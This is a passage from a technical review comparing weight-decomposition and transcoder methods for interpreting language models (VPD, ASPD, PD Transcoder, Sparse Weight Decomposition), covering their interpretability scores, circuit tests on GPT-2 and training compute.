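Another limitation is that the score only covers tokens where the target is active, while the deletion affects every token because an edited weight matrix has no gates. The score therefore leaves out damage to other texts, which would be the main worry for an engineer who wanted to erase one topic.

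### A reference that resembles the transcoder

The reference SAE might favour PD Transcoder over the other methods. Both learn to reconstruct the matrix's output, and both use BatchTopK with 32 active units, the same learning rate and the same Matryoshka scheme of nested dictionaries. The two sparse dictionaries are therefore likely to learn similar directions, which would help PD Transcoder in both tests.

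VPD only requires that deleting unimportant subcomponents leaves the final prediction unchanged, so a deletion can disturb many features at the matrix's output as long as later layers don't use them. The editing test counts these changes as damage. A fairer test for VPD would delete the subcomponents behind one behaviour and measure which of the model's predictions change.

The choice of reference probably doesn't explain the whole gap. VPD with the local loss also trains on the matrix's output, but it did worse than plain VPD at editing GPT-2 and about the same on the other two models. SAE features are also reasonable editing targets, even if VPD was not built to edit them.

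### Tracing a known circuit in GPT-2

Cao and colleagues also applied ASPD to all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small, with 6,144 pieces per matrix. They studied the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model completes with "Mary". Earlier research had identified the attention heads responsible for this completion, so they could compare their results with those findings.

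One of these is an induction head, which attends from the second "John" to the word that followed the first. ASPD found a query piece active on names and a key piece active on words that follow names. Deleting this pair from the weights removed this attention pattern. In a later head, which helps the model avoid repeating "John", deleting a different pair greatly reduced the attention to the second "John". These deletions directly test what the pieces do and are more convincing than the small percentages in the editing test.

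The pieces were often broader than the circuit seems to require. Cao and colleagues found none specific to "Mary", or to the word after "John" in the induction head. They also found many pieces active on words after names, but only a few of these mattered. They suggest feature splitting as one possible reason. VPD's ablation loss should discourage such splitting, but ASPD has no such loss.

### Filtering out low importances

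Bushnaq and colleagues had found that VPD's intruder scores improve a lot if importances below 0.1 don't count. Cao and colleagues therefore repeated the intruder and overlap tests with this cut-off.

| Method | GPT-2 | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPD, any importance above 0 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| VPD, importance above 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| VPD with local loss, above 0 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
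| VPD with local loss, above 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| PD Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |

With the cut-off, VPD performs as well as PD Transcoder on GPT-2. This agrees with the result on the four-layer model, where VPD with the same cut-off was competitive with transcoders trained layer by layer. The two studies seem to disagree about VPD mostly because they tested it on different models.

The cut-off does not fix plain VPD on Gemma or Qwen. Its overlap on Gemma stays at 0.46, so the subcomponents duplicate one another both when they are important and when they are barely active. With the local loss and the cut-off, however, VPD scores 0.38 on Gemma, well above chance and above PD Transcoder's 0.29, and its overlap of 0.04 is also lower than PD Transcoder's. On Qwen it remains far behind. Given the Gemma result, Cao and colleagues go too far when they conclude that neither version of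 VPD produces interpretable units on the larger models.

They did not apply the cut-off to the matching test. In that test, the judge also sees passages where a subcomponent may be barely important, so VPD's score of 0.31 on GPT-2 could well be too low.

### Holding VPD's sparsity at the target

Plain VPD controls sparsity only through a penalty. Cao and colleagues found that this penalty was often too weak or too strong, which made the units active on far too many tokens or far too few. They added a controller that compares the number of active units with the target during training and adjusts the penalty. The controller loosens the penalty three times as fast as it tightens it, and leaves it unchanged when the number is within about 15% of the target.

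All the runs with the local loss used this controller. Cao and colleagues left it out of the main VPD runs to stay close to the original method, but tested it with VPD separately. It lowered the intruder score from 0.37 to 0.34 on GPT-2 and from 0.22 to 0.20 on Qwen, and the editing ratio on GPT-2 from 0.9 to 0.2. A badly chosen level of sparsity is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for VPD's poor results.

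### Adding and removing the VPD losses

VPD has two losses that PD Transcoder lacks. The *sum loss* makes the subcomponents add up to the original matrix, and the *ablation loss* makes the unimportant ones removable. Cao and colleagues added each to PD Transcoder and removed each from VPD with the local loss. The table gives the intruder scores.

| Run | GPT-2 | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| PD Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
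| PD Transcoder, sum loss added | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| PD Transcoder, ablation loss added | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| VPD with local loss | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| VPD with local loss, sum loss removed | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| VPD with local loss, ablation loss removed | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

The sum loss makes PD Transcoder's units less coherent, most of all on Qwen. Heimersheim's example of three features in a plane may explain why. In that example, the pieces add up to 1.5 times the matrix when each feature has its own piece, so a method that forces the pieces to sum to the matrix has to give up some of the one-to-one match between pieces and features. The effects on the other tests are less consistent. The matching score rose from 0.94 to 1.14 on GPT-2, the highest in the study, but fell from 0.64 to 0.22 on Qwen. In the editing test, the target's share of the change stayed nearly the same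 on every model.

The ablation loss reduces PD Transcoder to chance on GPT-2 and nearly to chance on Qwen. This isn't necessarily a fault of VPD's central idea, because Cao and colleagues had to change the loss to fit a transcoder. Their version switches on a random half of the inactive latents, about 12,000 extra units in GPT-2 and 18,000 in the other models. VPD can handle this because its subcomponents add up to the original matrix, so the output is right when all of them are on. A transcoder without the sum loss has no such guarantee. None of the runs combined the ablation loss with the sum loss, which would have been the proper test. Cao and colleagues still think the ablation loss could be valuable for editing, and removing it from VPD made the edits worse.

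The last row of the table, VPD without the ablation loss, is the most informative about why VPD fails. This version does not use the model's final predictions. It learns from the output of its own matrix, as PD Transcoder does, but on Qwen it scores 0.27 while PD Transcoder scores 0.60. So a training signal that has to travel back through too many layers cannot fully explain the failure. The sum loss cannot fully explain it either, because removing that loss makes little difference.

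The runs have other differences that could matter more. VPD computes its gates with a transformer, while PD Transcoder uses one vector per unit. VPD makes its gates sparse with a penalty instead of BatchTopK, and its learning rate is one-sixth of PD Transcoder's. PD Transcoder also uses nested dictionaries and a loss that revives dead units. Giving VPD's gates to PD Transcoder, or BatchTopK to VPD, would help show which of these differences matter.

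### How the VPD baseline compares with the original

Cao and colleagues followed the published VPD code closely, but their setting was very different from the one where Bushnaq and colleagues got VPD to work.

| Setting | Four-layer model | Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 4 | 12, 26 and 36 |
| Matrices decomposed together | 24 | 1 |
| Subcomponents per matrix | 512 to 3,584 | 24,576 or 36,864 |
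| Active subcomponents per matrix | 8.5 on average | 32 intended |
| Gate network for GPT-2 | – | 4 blocks, 512 wide |
| Gate network for the other models | 8 blocks, 2,048 wide | 5 blocks, 1,024 wide |
| Weight of the importance penalty | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Learning rate of the search for harmful masks | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Search steps per batch | 3 | 3 |

Bushnaq and colleagues say the importance penalty and the two learning rates need the most tuning on a new model. Cao and colleagues used the same values for all three models. Their sparsity controller partly compensates by changing the importance penalty by a factor of up to 1,000, but it is set to reach a number of active units, not a good decomposition. They took the learning rates unchanged from the four-layer model. Bushnaq and colleagues also expected deeper models to need more search steps and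 a lower learning rate for the search.

Giving both methods the same number of units may also have hurt VPD. Bushnaq and colleagues advise using no more than about twice as many subcomponents as the matrix needs. GPT-2's residual stream is as wide as the four-layer model's, but its matrix got nearly seven times as many subcomponents as the matrix with the most in that model. Large dictionaries are normal for transcoders, so the equal count suits them better than it suits VPD.

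The gate network may also be too small. Bushnaq and colleagues made theirs wider than the target model's residual stream and expected larger models to need larger gate networks. For Qwen, Cao and colleagues used one a quarter as wide as the residual stream. A smaller network may be enough for one matrix, since Bushnaq and colleagues' network took the inputs of 24 matrices. But it still has to predict 36,864 importances, and a gate network that can't distinguish similar inputs would give many subcomponents the same pattern of activity. VPD's high overlap on Gemma and Qwen would fit this explanation.

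The sum loss also differs. Bushnaq and colleagues average the squared errors over all 28 million decomposed weights before multiplying by 10⁷, which gives each squared error a weight of about 0.35. Cao and colleagues' formula sums the errors instead and multiplies by 1,000. If their code follows the formula, their loss is roughly 2,800 times as strong. But removing the loss barely changed the intruder scores, so this difference probably isn't what went wrong.

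VPD also trained on less text here than in the original study, and decomposing only one matrix changes what it can learn. When VPD masks one matrix out of more than 200, the residual stream still carries the contributions of all the others to the output. If even a badly damaged matrix hardly affects the final prediction, the training loss differs little between one set of subcomponents and another. In the four-layer model, VPD often masked many matrices at once, and mistakes had a larger effect.

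The simplest check would be whether VPD succeeded by its own standards. Bushnaq and colleagues recommend tracking how well the masked model preserves the original predictions, especially under harmful masks, but Cao and colleagues' tables don't include this measure for any method. Without it, we can't tell whether VPD preserved Qwen's predictions well and still produced incoherent units, which would be a problem with the method, or whether the run failed to train.

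With only one matrix per model, it is also hard to attribute poor results to model size. Gemma's matrix is inside an MLP layer, and even PD Transcoder did badly on it while doing well on the much larger Qwen. Testing several matrices from the same model would separate the effect of a matrix's position from that of model size. Running ASPD and PD Transcoder on the four-layer model would also help, because Bushnaq and colleagues have published both the model and a VPD decomposition that they tuned themselves.

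## Sparse weight factors against transcoders on single matrices

A month before ASPD, *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* introduced another way to split a single matrix, called SWD. It keeps every unit active on each token but gives each one fewer connections, whereas transcoders and VPD keep few units active. SWD is meant to find *circuits*, small sets of units that account for a model's behaviour on one task. In the paper's experiments, SWD affected the model's loss as little as transcoders did, used less than 1% as much training data, and produced smaller circuits. These results hold under the paper's own protocol, but they don't show that the units can be interpreted individually.

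### Factoring a matrix

SWD replaces a weight matrix $W$ with the product of two matrices that contain many zeros:

$$W\approx UV^{\top}=\sum_c u_cv_c^{\top}.$$

Unit $c$ reads $v_c^{\top}x$ from the input and writes that multiple of $u_c$ to the output. The number of units is normally the smaller of the matrix's two dimensions. SWD looks for the factors that minimise

$$\mathbb E_x\,\|Wx-UV^{\top}x\|^2\qquad\text{with}\qquad \|U\|_0+\|V\|_0\le K,$$

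where $\|\cdot\|_0$ counts nonzero entries. The team sets the budget $K$ through the sparsity $s=1-K/\|W\|_0$. At $s=0.5$, the two factors together have half as many nonzero entries as $W$.

Finding the best factors exactly is infeasible, so SWD uses an approximate solver that Boža and Macko (2024) developed for compressing networks. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on some text and compute $G$, the average of $xx^{\top}$ over tokens. If $D=W-UV^{\top}$, the error equals $\mathrm{tr}(DGD^{\top})$, so the solver needs nothing else from the text.
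2. Divide the budget. For a rectangular $W$, one factor is square and gets nonzero values in a quarter of its entries. The other factor gets the rest.
3. Rescale $W$ so that inputs with large typical values count for more. Start with the identity matrix as the square factor and a copy of the rescaled $W$, without its smallest entries, as the other.
4. Hold one factor fixed and improve the other, then swap. Each update alternates between a least-squares fit and a pruning step that keeps the largest entries. The team ran 40 rounds on GPT-2 and 8 on larger models.
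5. Fix the positions of the nonzero entries and refit the values in one factor.

The matrix from GPT-2 small has 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs, so SWD splits it into 768 units. A unit without zeros would have 3,840 connections. At $s=0.5$, an average unit has 1,536, reading from 1,344 neurons and writing to 192 coordinates of the residual stream. At $s=0.75$, it has 768 connections.

### Differences from VPD subcomponents

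An SWD unit is a rank-one matrix like a VPD subcomponent, but it isn't gated by a causal importance. All 768 units contribute to every token, with positive or negative activations. VPD and transcoders can in principle give each of thousands of overlapping features its own unit, but SWD can't because its number of units is fixed.

SWD doesn't satisfy parameter faithfulness either. At $s=0.75$, the difference between $UV^{\top}$ and the GPT-2 matrix had a Frobenius norm 41.5% as large as the matrix's own. Replacing $G$ with the identity matrix, which requires no text, reduced this to 36.6% but raised the model's loss more, because the solver no longer had information about which inputs matter most.

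SWD's objective also has no counterpart to VPD's ablation loss. The team looks for removable units only afterwards, one task at a time.

### Matching the loss with less data

The team replaced one MLP output matrix from the middle of each of five models and trained transcoders of two sizes on the same matrices for comparison. VPD with its original loss could not match the other methods, even after 1.6 billion tokens on GPT-2, so the VPD baseline in the table is a variant that learns to reproduce the matrix's output. This variant keeps the causal importances but drops the random and adversarial ablations, so it does not test VPD's central idea.

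The table gives the number of tokens each method used and the rise in cross-entropy loss on held-out text, with SWD at $s=0.5$.

| Model | SWD tokens | SWD rise | Transcoder tokens | Transcoder rise | VPD variant tokens | VPD variant rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 16,384 | 0.0009 | 2.0M | 0.0005 to 0.0010 | 4.2M | 0.0009 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1,024 | 0.0012 | 25.2M | 0.0017 to 0.0020 | 16.8M | 0.0007 |
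| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,024 | 0.0007 | 25.2M to 33.6M | −0.0001 | 4.2M | 0.0012 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2,048 | 0.0007 | 25.2M | 0.0012 to 0.0015 | 16.8M | 0.0009 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2,048 | −0.0004 | 67.1M to 134.2M | 0.0004 to 0.0007 | 200M | 0.0018 |

SWD used at most 0.8% as many tokens as any baseline here, but this bound doesn't hold at every sparser setting. At $s=0.75$, SWD used about a million tokens on the Qwen2.5 models, which is 3% to 4% of what the transcoders used and, on the 1.5B model, a quarter of what the VPD variant used.

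The saving is real but unsurprising, because a transcoder starts from random weights and has to learn from examples what the matrix does, while SWD starts from the matrix. An exact factorization would need no text. As a control, the team used singular value decomposition, which reproduced the GPT-2 matrix almost perfectly (the loss rose by 0.000002) but has no zeros in its factors. SWD's achievement is therefore to remove many connections while raising the loss only slightly.

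The loss is also an insensitive measure when only one matrix changes. On GPT-2, SWD at $s=0.75$ reconstructs the original weights with 41.5% error, but the loss rises by only 0.008. Qwen3.5-27B predicted very slightly better with the SWD factors than with its own weights, so differences of this size are probably noise. The loss increase from deleting the matrix would provide a reference point for these changes.

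Equal loss also does not mean equal sparsity, since SWD uses all its units on every token. With longer training and a stronger sparsity penalty, the transcoders might reach the same loss with fewer active latents, and perhaps with smaller circuits. On GPT-2 they were trained on 2 million tokens, while Cao and colleagues trained theirs on 2 billion.

### Finding circuits

The team extracted circuits for four tasks on GPT-2: completing a range of years with a later year ("greater-than"), the "Mary and John" completion that Cao and colleagues studied, naming the next argument in a Python function's documentation, and choosing a gendered pronoun. They left out greater-than for the Qwen models because their tokenizer splits the numbers into several tokens.

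For each task, let $g$ be the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the wrong ones, and let $z_c=v_c^{\top}x$ be a unit's activation. The team ranked units by

$$a_c=\mathbb E\left[\max\left(0,\;z_c\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_c}\right)\right],$$

which estimates how much each unit raises the margin $g$. They then took the top $k$ units and ran two tests on new examples. *Sufficiency* is the share of the margin that remains when every other unit is fixed at its average activation. *Necessity* is the drop in the margin when the top $k$ units are fixed at their averages instead. The size of a circuit is the smallest number of units, or of nonzero connections in those units, that reaches a given score.

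At matched loss on GPT-2, SWD needed fewer units and far fewer connections than the transcoders and the VPD variant on all four tasks. It also needed fewer connections on all the Qwen models.

The clearest figures come from a repeat of the GPT-2 test with removed units set to zero. To keep the whole margin on the greater-than task, SWD needed 12,303 connections and the smaller transcoder needed 184,320, about 15 times as many. The transcoder's circuit had 48 latents with 3,840 connections each. SWD's had about 16 units, judging by the average of 768 connections per unit. SWD therefore used about a third as many units, each with about a fifth as many connections because of the zeros inside it.

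These figures are for SWD at $s=0.75$, which is outside the team's matching rule. The rule allows the two methods' loss increases to differ by up to 0.001, but SWD raised the loss by 0.0083 and the transcoder by 0.0005. At the matched setting, SWD's units have twice as many connections as at $s=0.75$, so the zeros would contribute a factor of 2.5.

Counting connections also favours SWD by design, because transcoder training doesn't reward zeros in the weights. Every latent on this matrix has about 3,840 connections, whatever it does. The connections lead to single neurons and single coordinates of the residual stream, which are poor units of explanation because of superposition, so a list of 1,344 neurons isn't obviously easier to understand than a list of 3,072.

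### Random units and whole layers

The number of units is a fairer measure, but the team's controls show that it has limits. These controls also split the GPT-2 matrix exactly, one by singular value decomposition and the other by ten random rotations. Both needed more connections than SWD, which confirms that the zeros matter. SWD also needed fewer units in most cases, but both controls were competitive on the Mary and John task and at low necessity levels on the documentation task. There is no reason to expect a random rotation to pick out meaningful units, so a small circuit on the Mary and John task is weak evidence that its units are real mechanisms.

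That task may depend little on this matrix, since earlier research traced it mainly to attention heads. The same may be true of the documentation task. The version of SWD that uses no text kept 96% of the margin there with only three units, at $s=0.375$, but the rest of the model was intact, so perhaps most of the margin would have survived without any units from this matrix. Necessity is the more informative test in such cases.

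On a whole MLP layer of GPT-2, with SWD factoring both matrices and keeping the nonlinear function, SWD often needed fewer connections than a standard transcoder to reach the same necessity. The transcoder was competitive in several of the comparisons by sufficiency and by number of units. The results were probably mixed partly because a transcoder latent for the whole layer has 768 inputs and 768 outputs, or 1,536 connections, which is also the average for an SWD unit in the output matrix at $s=0.5$. SWD needs units in the input matrix as well.

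The team also factored all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small. The combined errors raised the loss to 3.90, and retraining the nonzero entries on 16 million tokens lowered it to 3.44. *Sparse Weight Decomposition Checkpoints*, the page for the released factors, lists this version's loss as 0.15 above the original model's. After retraining, the units belong to a model slightly different from the original. The baseline for SWD in this experiment was a network trained from scratch with sparse weights, not a transcoder. It reached a loss of 3.45 after 2.9 billion tokens.

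### Are the units interpretable?

Cao and colleagues dismiss SWD in half a sentence, grouping it with singular value decomposition as "limited in interpretability". They don't run SWD in their main experiments. The SWD team has little evidence against this claim, because they report no intruder detection scores and no explanations for a random sample of units.

They examined six units by hand, from three layers of a GPT-2 circuit for the greater-than task. For each unit, they collected the 20 strongest activations in 2,048 tokens of Wikipedia text and had GPT-5.5 label the unit. Four labels concerned numbers, quantities or measurements, which suits that task, and the other two concerned punctuation and species names. Three more units in an appendix were labelled "mixed lexical", "event/time" and "numeric/year".

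This result is hard to interpret because most of the published excerpts are evidently about lobsters and contain many numbers, such as body lengths, depths and dates of classification. Units chosen at random might also get number labels on such text. Labelling some random units from the same passages would be an easy way to check.

The team found stronger effects in individual cases. For example, removing one unit from an attention head's query matrix moved most of the head's attention to the first word of a prompt. But they chose this case as the clearest among 2,160 combinations of prompts, heads and unit pairs, so it doesn't show what a typical unit does.

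The objection is therefore plausible but untested. There is also a structural reason to expect it to hold: 768 units that respond to every token must each serve many purposes. The SWD team defines a unit as a sparse path through the matrix and warns against assuming that it stands for a single concept. An intruder test on each unit's strongest activations, with SVD units and single neurons for comparison, would settle most of the question.

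A circuit can also pass both of the SWD team's tests without being specific to its task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) therefore also measured, in seven models, whether the same parts recur across examples of a task and whether those parts are unique to it. The SWD team did not report how much the circuits for their tasks overlap.

### Removing units in other combinations

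The circuit tests remove units in one fixed order, either the top $k$ or everything else. Bushnaq and colleagues show that such a test can mislead. On the prompt "The princess lost her crown", their four-layer model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched for the smallest set of VPD subcomponents that predicts "her" with all the others switched off, and found six, which raised the probability to 0.895. When an optimiser switched some of the others partly back on, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that accounted for this partial reactivation kept 150 subcomponents, and the probability was still 0.443 when an optimiser tried to lower it in the same way.

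SWD's circuits resemble the set of six because the team tests them with all other units fixed at once. Their sizes can be compared with those of transcoder circuits tested the same way, but not with those of circuits that must keep working under arbitrary removals.

The nearest evidence comes from a study of pairs of units in one GPT-2 layer. In the output matrix, the correlation between two units' contributions was below 0.005 in 95% of pairs and at most 0.345. In the input matrix, which is followed by a nonlinear function, the team compared the effect of removing two units together with the sum of their separate effects. The mismatch was typically about 9% of the size of the units' own effects, and at most 22%. Pairs are therefore fairly independent, but small mismatches could add up across hundreds of units. A direct test would keep the roughly 16 units of the greater-than circuit and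 switch different subsets of the other 750 back on.

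## Training cost and tuning effort in the comparisons

Sparse Weight Decomposition can work with as few as a thousand tokens because it starts from the weights, but parameter decomposition can still take a lot of computation with that start. VPD also fits its subcomponents to the weights first, in a 400-step warm-up, and on the four-layer model it then trained for 400,000 steps on 13.1 billion tokens. The transcoders it was compared with trained on 500 million tokens and used far less computation per token.

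### What one training step involves

A transcoder trained layer by layer needs only the inputs and outputs of its MLP layer. A researcher can run the model once, store these activations and train the transcoder without running the model again. Each training step multiplies the stored inputs by the encoder and decoder matrices, compares the result with the stored outputs and updates the matrices.

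A VPD step needs the whole model several times:

1. The original model runs once, to supply the correct predictions and the activations that the importance network reads.
2. The importance network runs forward and backward.
3. The model runs forward and backward with random masks.
4. The model runs forward and backward three more times with adversarial masks. The first two runs only make the masks more harmful, and the third also trains the subcomponents.

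The adversarial search also needs a lot of memory. Bushnaq and colleagues gave each subcomponent its own mask setting at all 32,768 token positions in a batch, so the search carries about 1.3 billion values from one batch to the next.

The published settings do not include computing time, but they are enough to roughly estimate the number of arithmetic operations. Vigouroux and Sharkey count two operations per weight per token, and twice as many operations for a backward pass as for a forward pass. The table's operation counts for the four-layer model are estimates based on these rules. The transcoder figures include one forward pass to produce the activations.

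| Run | Operations per token | Tokens | Total operations | VPD's total is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPD | 7.4 billion | 13.1 billion | 9.7 × 10¹⁹ | – |
| PLTs, 4,096 latents per layer | 0.2 billion | 0.5 billion | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 900 times |
| PLTs, 32,768 latents per layer | 1.3 billion | 0.5 billion | 6.4 × 10¹⁷ | 150 times |
| CLT, 4,096 latents per layer | 0.3 billion | 0.5 billion | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ | 590 times |
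| CLT, 32,768 latents per layer | 2.2 billion | 0.5 billion | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 90 times |
| PLTs, 4,096 latents, trained on the final output | 0.6 billion | 0.5 billion | 3.0 × 10¹⁷ | 320 times |

VPD needs about 3 to 35 times as many operations per token as a transcoder. The importance network, with about 540 million parameters, accounts for 45% of VPD's total, and the three adversarial passes account for another 40%. Unlike the transcoders, VPD also decomposes the attention matrices, but these account for only about a sixth of the operations used to apply the subcomponents.

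By the same count, decomposing the model with VPD took more than four times as much compute as Bushnaq and colleagues had used to train it. The 16 layerwise transcoder runs in their comparison (PLTs and CLTs, each at two dictionary sizes and four sparsity levels) together used about 8% as much compute as the one VPD run.

These figures leave out memory traffic, hardware efficiency and the small remainder that VPD keeps for each matrix, so they are only rough, order-of-magnitude estimates. Vigouroux and Sharkey estimate that one of their runs used about 7% of the operations of the full VPD run. The count used here also gives 7%, assuming three adversarial passes per step.

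### From APD to the VPD recipe

APD's main computational burden was memory, because each component was a vector the size of the whole network. For the four-layer model, 1,000 such components would take 28 billion numbers, while VPD's 38,912 subcomponents take about 121 million.

APD was also extremely sensitive to its settings, above all the preset number of active components. Bushnaq and colleagues explain in the SPD paper that each training step updated only the components APD had selected, so a component left out by mistake got no training signal. SPD's random masks leave nearly every subcomponent partly active, so these get a training signal on every input.

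SPD has five settings besides the optimiser's. Its developers say the strength of the importance penalty needs much less precise tuning than APD's preset number, but the values they used ranged 600-fold, from 0.003 on the smallest toy model to 0.000005 on the three-layer network. Differences between the networks probably explain part of this range, but a newcomer would not have known which value to try first.

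One of SPD's losses masked a single matrix at a time, which takes a separate pass for every matrix. On the four-layer model, that would have meant 24 extra passes per step. VPD replaced them with one pass that masks a random selection of matrices, but it added computation elsewhere through adversarial passes and a larger importance network. SPD's importance functions had 49 parameters each in most of the toy models. At that size, the functions for 38,912 subcomponents would total 1.9 million parameters, and VPD's importance network is about 280 times as large.

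The VPD recipe for a new model keeps equal weights on the two reconstruction losses and the same schedule for the exponent $p$, and it gives starting points for other settings. An exploratory run with too many subcomponents shows how many the model uses, which helps set the number for the next run. The weight on the sum penalty can increase by factors of ten until the subcomponents alone reproduce the model almost perfectly. The importance penalty needs more careful tuning, because the decomposition collapses and reconstructs the output poorly if the penalty is too strong, and too many subcomponents stay active if it is too weak.

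Testing a value of this penalty is slow because L0 starts high and falls throughout training as $p$ falls, so early values are of little use for predicting the final one. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest watching the importance loss early in training instead. With a TopK transcoder, the researcher chooses L0 directly, and a trial run takes a small fraction of the compute.

### Decomposing only what one behaviour needs

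A researcher who wants to explain one behaviour may not need a full decomposition. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied SPD to GPT-2 small with two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". The run took 20,000 steps with both sentences in every batch, so it processed well under a million tokens. It found 96 active subcomponents. Three in the first MLP layer responded only to parts of the athletes' names. Suppressing these three subcomponents' directions in the original weights made the model much less likely to predict the correct sport and had little effect on other facts.

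With so little text, most of the model is idle, and training can use those parts to build a shortcut. For example, a few new pieces in the last layer could output "golf" directly, and we would learn nothing about GPT-2. Christensen and Smith countered this by masking only a random subset of the layers at a time, so that a shortcut could not depend on any one layer. They also measured how much a better importance function slows training. On a toy model with sequences of 1,024 tokens, giving the function access to other tokens cut the training speed from 9 steps per second to 2, or to 6 with optimised code.

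A second problem with restricting the text is that removing the resulting pieces can also damage the model's predictions on ordinary text. This happened when Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed a 12-layer model using only the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". These prompts produce activations in only a few directions, and nothing constrains what the pieces do in the others.

Their targeted method therefore adds a second stream of ordinary text and gives each matrix a catch-all remainder. The remainder stays fully on for ordinary text, but the adversarial search may remove it on the target text, so the subcomponents have to produce the output there without it. Mechanisms that matter only for ordinary text can stay in the remainder, where they add nothing to the importance penalty. In the 12-layer model, the method found 248 subcomponents. Removing the ones specific to a prompt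 erased that prompt's completion and left other predictions almost unchanged. Swapping the write directions of two pairs made the model complete "import numpy as" with "pd".

The savings come from smaller decompositions and shorter training. The targeted method needed as few as five subcomponents per matrix and about 500 steps to recover three of the 100 functions in the compressed-computation network. Recovering all 100 functions took at least 100 subcomponents per matrix and 2,500 steps.

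For the four-layer language model, Vigouroux and Sharkey chose CSS, the language used to style web pages, as the target. This run, which used about 7% of VPD's compute, kept 1,638 subcomponents, with about 90 active per token, and had a divergence of 0.45 under adversarial masks. The full decomposition had 205 active per token and a divergence of 0.93. However, its figures cover all kinds of text, and CSS was probably an easier target because it is repetitive.

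Dictionaries can also be trained on narrow text. Other groups have trained SAEs on a single domain, such as clinical notes, but to get better features rather than to reduce training compute. No one seems to have compared a targeted decomposition with a transcoder trained on the same narrow text.

### The settings behind each run

The next table lists the main language-model runs. A dash means the published settings include no figure. Parameter counts for the importance networks are estimates based on their published widths.

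| Run | Training text | Units | Importance network | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPD, four-layer model (Bushnaq and colleagues) | 13.1 billion tokens | 38,912 | 540 million parameters | – |
| Transcoders, four-layer model (Bushnaq and colleagues) | 0.5 billion tokens | About 4,000 or 32,000 per layer | None | – |
| VPD, one matrix per model (Cao and colleagues) | 2 billion tokens | 24,576 or 36,864 | 26 million (GPT-2) or about 110 million | – |
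| ASPD and PD Transcoder, one matrix per model (Cao and colleagues) | 2 billion tokens | 24,576 or 36,864 | None beyond the encoder | – |
| ASPD, all of GPT-2 small (Cao and colleagues) | 2 billion tokens | 442,368 | None beyond the encoders | 4 GPUs |
| SPD, GPT-2 small (Christensen and Smith) | 2 sentences, 20,000 steps | 768 per matrix | 64 neurons per subcomponent | – |
| Targeted, CSS (Vigouroux and Sharkey) | 1.6 billion tokens of CSS and 1.6 billion of general text | 6,584 | 52 million parameters | – |

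Only one run has a hardware figure, and it omits the GPU type and the number of hours. None of the settings lists includes the number of trial runs before the published one. Bushnaq and colleagues report repeats with five random seeds and four decomposition sizes, but these tested how stable the results were and give no information about the search for good settings.

Methods trained on the same number of tokens, as in Cao and colleagues' study, can still use different amounts of compute. For the matrix in the middle of Qwen-3-8B, PD Transcoder needs to run the model only up to that layer. VPD has to run the upper half of the model forward and backward four more times per step, and also run its importance network. VPD therefore did poorly on Qwen despite using more compute than PD Transcoder.

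### Who tuned what

In every comparison, the method that did best overall came from the team that ran it.

| Comparison | Best method, from the team itself | Settings varied for that method | Settings varied for its rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy models | SPD | Importance penalty, learning rate, number of subcomponents, size of importance functions | APD's scores came from its own developers |
| Four-layer model | VPD | Up to six, three of them extensively | Transcoders: sparsity and dictionary size, at one learning rate |
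| GPT-2, Gemma and Qwen | ASPD | The setting that revives unused latents differed between models | VPD: the size of the importance network differed, but not the learning rates or loss weights |
| Single matrices, five models | Sparse Weight Decomposition | Sparsity and amount of text | Transcoders: two dictionary sizes and training length |

This pattern can arise without carelessness, because teams publish methods that work and know their own method best. The toy-model comparison handled this well, since each method's scores came from people who had tuned it. Bushnaq and colleagues similarly had a specialist in BatchTopK train their transcoders. Cao and colleagues had no such help with VPD, and they ran extra tests of its threshold and loss weights without searching for its best settings. They set the loss weights to keep the losses in proportion to one another, which makes the models comparable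 but doesn't make VPD work as well as it can.

Transcoder users also have more shared experience to draw on. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge published an early report on SAEs for superposition in December 2022, and transcoders for language models followed in June 2024. After the 2022 report, several groups developed TopK, BatchTopK, nested dictionaries and a loss that revives unused latents. Cao and colleagues used all of these except plain TopK in PD Transcoder and ASPD. When VPD appeared in April 2026, researchers had more than three years of practice training SAEs and almost two training transcoders. Parameter decomposition was 15 months old, and nearly all the practical advice on it came from the group that had invented it. That group also knew dictionaries well, since Sharkey and Braun worked on VPD.

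### What an equal-compute comparison would need

The larger PLTs for the four-layer model could have trained on about 76 billion tokens with the compute used for VPD, more than the 52 billion used to train the model itself. The compute used for those PLTs would have covered about 2,600 of VPD's 400,000 steps. No published comparison gives the transcoders' loss after much longer training or the quality of a VPD run designed for much less compute. Results from partway through the long VPD run would not show how well such a shorter run would do, because $p$ reaches its final value only at the last step.

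Equal compute would probably help the dictionaries in both large comparisons, since they were trained with less. Equal tuning could help either method, because Bushnaq and colleagues tried only one learning rate for the transcoders, while Cao and colleagues took VPD's learning rates from a much smaller model. Each team would have to report its discarded runs and their GPU hours to account for tuning as well. The public training logs for the four-layer model may already contain some of these figures.
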